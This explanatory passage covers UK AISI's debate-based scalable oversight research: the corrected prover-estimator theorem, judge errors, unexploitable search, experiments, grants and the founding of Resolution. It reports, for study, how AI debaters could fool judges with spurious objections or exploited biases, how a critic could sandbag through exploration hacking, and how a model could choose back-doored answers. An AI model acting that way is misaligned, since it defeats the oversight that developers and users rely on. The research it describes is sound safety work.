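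The bound may be far higher than a real estimator would need. A more worrying problem is that nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but not whether training would find him. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from August 2025, asks for natural assumptions that would allow a faster construction and says exponential time is probably unavoidable without them.

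### The error in the 2025 theorem

The main theorem in the June 2025 preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and fixed it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit them in the version dated 23 July 2026.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | ρ below 1; the theorem uses ρ = 1/2 | ρ = 4 for the drug studies, ρ = q for a proof that needs every step |
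| Correct answers at equilibrium | more than 1 − 4ε | more than 1 − 5ε |
| Factor in the estimator's size | 2^(2q) | 2^(3q) |
| Difference in reward | about 1/n, where n is the length of the question | about 1/ρ^d |

The old definition assumed that Bob's error on each subclaim stayed small whatever the answers to earlier subclaims were. Many drug studies could then all be wrong only by a rare coincidence, and an error in the conclusion could be smaller than the errors in the subclaims. But each round of a debate draws only one sequence of answers, so Alice can't check what Bob would have said after a different one. The new version equates ρ with fractional block sensitivity, an existing measure in complexity theory that allows for errors that occur together. This makes ρ at least 1 if the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all.

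This affected the safety case because Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments among its main ingredients. Only the completeness half of the theorem uses stability, so the limit on a dishonest Alice's reward did not depend on the faulty definition. But the equilibrium theorem needs both halves, so for thirteen months the safety case lacked the proof it depended on.

The change from 4ε to 5ε hardly matters. The loss of reward with depth matters more, because an honest prover's advantage now shrinks with every round unless ρ is close to 1. The estimator is also less efficient, and for q = 10 the factor in the bound rose from about a million to about a billion. If q is fixed, this is still within the polynomial factor that Buhl and colleagues asked for, but a factor of a billion would be impractical for training a model.

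### When arguments are unstable

Bob loses little by doubting an unstable argument, even an honest one, so Alice can't earn her reward. Instability makes the system less useful but no less safe, because it doesn't let Alice gain from false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers could tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked, since she can earn the full amount only by being right. That check relies on Bob playing well. If he holds back, as in exploration hacking, Alice's reward could rise without her answers improving.

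Safety does depend on stability if developers try to make arguments stable. The June 2025 version showed how to do this by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. But if ten studies share a faulty dataset, their majority can be stable and wrong. The protocol doesn't check for independence, and UK AISI asks how anyone could establish it in practice, given that human judges tend to share biases.

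UK AISI also expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to interpret a vague question before gathering evidence on it, and a wrong interpretation could ruin the rest of the argument. The June 2025 theorems treated such points as known to everyone, including Bob, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It hopes to prove that ruling out deliberate mistakes takes less stability than ruling out accidental ones. It was already asking whether the definition of stability was right almost a year before the correction.

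### Words that change their meaning

Alice might also use "safe" to mean "passed our tests" in one subclaim and "harmless in use" in another. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this kind of inconsistency through cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the protocol saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate followed, so it can't adjust its answer to fit that branch.

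Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, but the published protocol has a partial safeguard. In the last round, Alice must give the underlying pieces of her proof without seeing the rest of the debate, so her answers at that level have to fit a single proof whichever path led there. This doesn't stop words from changing meaning in the claims higher up. UK AISI lists bringing back cross-examination and counterarguments as an open problem, because an estimator who suspects that a word has changed its meaning can lower a probability but can't explain why.

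## What did the institute ask other researchers to solve, and what did it fund?

UK AISI published a list of open problems with its agenda in May 2025, seven theoretical and seven empirical, and admitted that many were still too vague to work on. Several of the theoretical problems concern prover-estimator debate. The team wanted to relax the requirement that Alice estimate probabilities accurately, and to find ways to turn unstable arguments into stable ones. It also asked whether learning theory could help find the situations in which a model would behave badly.

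The first empirical problem the team posed was to run debates with people or current AI systems and "verify that the debate game actually works". The team also wanted researchers to build models that deliberately hack their exploration, check whether obfuscated arguments and instability arise in practice, and design how people should rule on subclaims during training.

### When judges are reliably wrong

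One of the theoretical problems was to design a debate that tolerates systematic human error. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) develops the earlier idea that people are wrong on some small, unknown set of questions. He caps that set at a fraction ε (here the judges' error rate, not the system's) and adds a rule to the debate. Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, marks a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of some reference collection, which Irving calls μ. Whenever a person answers a marked question, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.

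If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. A claim that depends on a single human answer fails, because Bob can mark that question. If Alice can establish neither a claim nor its opposite, human error could have determined the answer, and the system should report the answer as uncertain.

μ could cover the questions people normally meet or the questions trained debaters would put to them. The choice matters a great deal because people might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions while debaters learn to ask almost only those. Bob's set is also far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate, asking it about each question as it comes up, and testing it on samples from μ to make sure it doesn't reject too many. The copy would need to have worked out a great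 deal in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid this.

Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the true answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes compare ordinary judges with expert teams who have more time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He conceded that this would base ε on competitiveness rather than safety.

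Dai also described a case where the rule seems to fail. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever halts, and μ covers all programs evenly. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny share of μ, so Bob can mark all of them and leave Alice with nothing to cite. Irving's reply didn't address this case. Limiting μ to the subject of the debate would stop Bob from doing this, but developers would then have to trust people on those specific questions, which is a stronger assumption.

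Dai raised a broader worry in comments on the forum version of UK AISI's safety case sketch. Debate may push judges into questions unlike any they have considered. People deal with such questions through philosophical reasoning, which is slow and may be hard for a simulated judge to learn. Dai also considers this reasoning fragile, because people accept bad philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Debaters trained to win could exploit this.

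Irving broadly agreed, and suggested turning parts of a difficult subject into formal rules. People could check the rules on familiar questions, and the debate could then rely on them instead of some human answers. Dai knew of no such formalisation in philosophy that had held up. He said decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, had looked good until people examined them closely. Irving thought both were still useful within limits, as Newtonian physics is. Dai asked what would happen to an AI that answered every physics question with Newtonian physics, especially if it had adversaries.

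Irving answered that people often know where a theory has been tested. Suppose they have theory A, and AI systems have discovered a better theory B that people can't reach even with debate. The debaters may still be able to convince a judge that a question lies outside the range where A is reliable, and the system can then decline to answer it. People would get no benefit from B, and Irving accepted that this could be fatal if, for example, competition between AI systems made B necessary. He put the probability that Dai's worries would matter lower than Dai did, "but not that low".

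The comparison with physics seems generous, because physicists can say at what speeds and sizes they have tested a theory and philosophers have no such scale. Irving pointed out that decision theorists already know of specific games in which the older theories fail, so some of the limits are known. Dai replied that decision theory was far more confusing than this. Declining to answer helps only if judges can recognise when a question is out of range, and they may get that wrong too.

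### Harmful choices among correct answers

Even with perfect judges, a system could do harm by choosing which correct answers to give. *Unexploitable search*, a companion post from the institute's team, gives the example of an AI that advises on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice is sound, but the AI never mentions the problems its users have overlooked. Most coding and research tasks have many acceptable answers, so a model can earn full reward while choosing among them for a hidden purpose.

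The proposed remedy is a game that makes the choice random. Bob picks a test that labels some answers "evil", and Alice gives an answer without knowing the test. She wins if the test doesn't flag her answer. If it does, Bob wins provided he can produce an unflagged answer that scores about as well. Bob can therefore exploit any habit Alice has. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose evenly among all the high-scoring answers. Suppose a thousand programs would do a job equally well and three of them contain a back door. A misaligned model could pick one of the three every time, but if Alice chose evenly, she would pick one of them 0.3% of the time.

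The team could guarantee only that at least half of Alice's answers would be good, and only if every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score. Existing training methods can also reward randomness, but a model can earn that reward by varying something harmless, such as the variable names in its code. The team hoped to avoid this by limiting Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe.

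One commenter objected that Bob could choose a test that flags good answers, which would push a well-behaved Alice towards bad ones. One of the post's authors replied that few of Bob's possible tests would concern safety, and that if nearly all high-scoring answers are harmless, choosing evenly among them will nearly always produce a harmless one. The author doubted that the game could rule out back doors in code when a single one would be catastrophic.

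The commenter preferred to penalise a model for departing from how a capable person would continue the work. The author thought this would limit the system to human ability and require a steady supply of human examples. The commenter added that debate could handle the research advice example if people would recognise the missing point once somebody raised it, because a critic would be rewarded for raising it. The game is therefore needed mainly for harms that people could not recognise even with a good explanation, or that build up over many answers.

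### Honest answers that are wrong

UK AISI asked for a formal definition of honesty, which could relax the requirements of the prover-estimator theorem. Alice might only have to report what she believes, including her doubts, instead of knowing the right answer to every subclaim.

But a less demanding target also gives a weaker result, because honest research can still be wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who include three of the safety case sketch's four authors, develop this point in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next is safe, and argue that it could end in disaster even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

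The trouble comes from tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't safely deploy a powerful model to see whether it does something terrible, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and must judge how informative those are. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Some of their mistakes will be unlike human ones, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" in an experiment meant to catch a model scheming.

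Combining the results is a separate problem. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Shared dependencies like this are more likely when the agents share weights and training data, and reviewers may not know about them.

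Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate solve this, because splitting up a safety assessment leaves subclaims that still need expert judgement, and current protocols can't properly recombine uncertain claims whose errors are related. The corrected definition of stability in prover-estimator debate allows for errors that occur together, but developers would still have to find out how likely that is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new protocols on problems that experts can solve and non-experts can't, where the evidence is correlated in complicated ways.

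### What experiments have found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In 2024 experiments, language models with the same advantage could help weaker judges, but without it debate was often no better than letting the judge answer alone.

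More recent work has trained models through debate. In the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, accuracy without a critic peaked and then fell as the model learned to fool the judge, while with a critic it held steady. This stability matters more than the critic's gain of about two points in peak accuracy, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

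The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Google DeepMind also describes a 2026 experiment by Wells, Pfau and others in which the model that solved the problems became more accurate, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections.

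*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training. According to Google DeepMind's summary, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Carro and colleagues studied how debate affects the answers of human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, and each judge chose between two answers before and after reading a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is encouraging, though they were still wrong more than four times in ten. Their accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

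Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. When human judges voted, with confident votes given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of seven AI judges became more accurate after discussion only if they combined different models and personas. When every judge was the same model, correct minorities gave in to the majority more often than mistaken minorities did. A panel is therefore poor protection against errors that its members share.

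Style can also mislead judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Rewriting one side's speeches to exploit common biases, for example with jargon or fallacies, moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. They used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an average rewrite might have less effect, but a debater trained to win would also select for speeches that sway judges.

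As in the Google DeepMind experiment, the judges in the Carro and Liu studies saw the whole debate, so neither study tested recursive debate. Nobody appears to have published a test of prover-estimator debate.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI intended to pay outside researchers to work on these problems. In a May 2025 post, Irving directed academics and nonprofits to grants of up to £200,000. In July 2025, the institute launched a larger fund, the Alignment Project, which offered up to £1 million per project, along with computing resources and advice from its alignment team.

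The institute's call for research covered many fields besides debate. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls debate "among the most promising candidates" for scalable oversight. The institute asked for debate questions on which a dishonest system could win with obfuscated arguments, and for tests in which the judge doesn't see everything the AI does. It also wanted a measure of the quality of research advice that doesn't simply track general progress in AI. For cognitive scientists, it proposed problems about human judges inspired by a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell.

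The fund opened with more than £15 million and grew to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants in February 2026, an average of about £450,000 each.

The announcement describes three of the projects, none of which is about debate. The closest is LawZero's Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses, another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language. Economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying incentives and what AI systems should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict which solution a model will settle on. This method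 could eventually help with the safety case's first claim, that training reaches the right equilibrium.

UK AISI said that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026. The project's website, *The Alignment Project*, now states that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### The departures and Resolution

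In May 2026, Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the institute for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He would continue to advise the institute, and he invited experienced researchers to apply for his job. He also planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research. Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts left the alignment team to found it with him, and more of their colleagues followed. The institute had promised grantees that the alignment team would support them.

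The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. They launched the organisation as Sequent and renamed it Resolution two weeks later, after discovering a startup called Sequent. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. The other $108 million is guaranteed, and is far more than the Alignment Project divided among 60 projects.

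Debate is now one of several approaches. In its launch post, Resolution lists it under scalable oversight, alongside learning theory, game theory, the study of models' personas and methods for estimating what models know. The founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. They still want asymptotic guarantees but don't expect to prove them for neural networks. They plan to make assumptions about training in their proofs and to make real training match those assumptions as closely as they can.

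They also plan to automate much of the research, despite the dangers that Bowkis and colleagues, cited in the launch post, described. They hope theory will help them tell real progress from apparent progress, since a result would have to survive both mathematical argument and experiment, but they admit this may not work in time. They combine fields partly to address a gap in the safety case. Debate would be useless, they write, if its equilibria were safe but practical training could not reach them, and they hope learning theory and game theory will show which equilibria training can reach.
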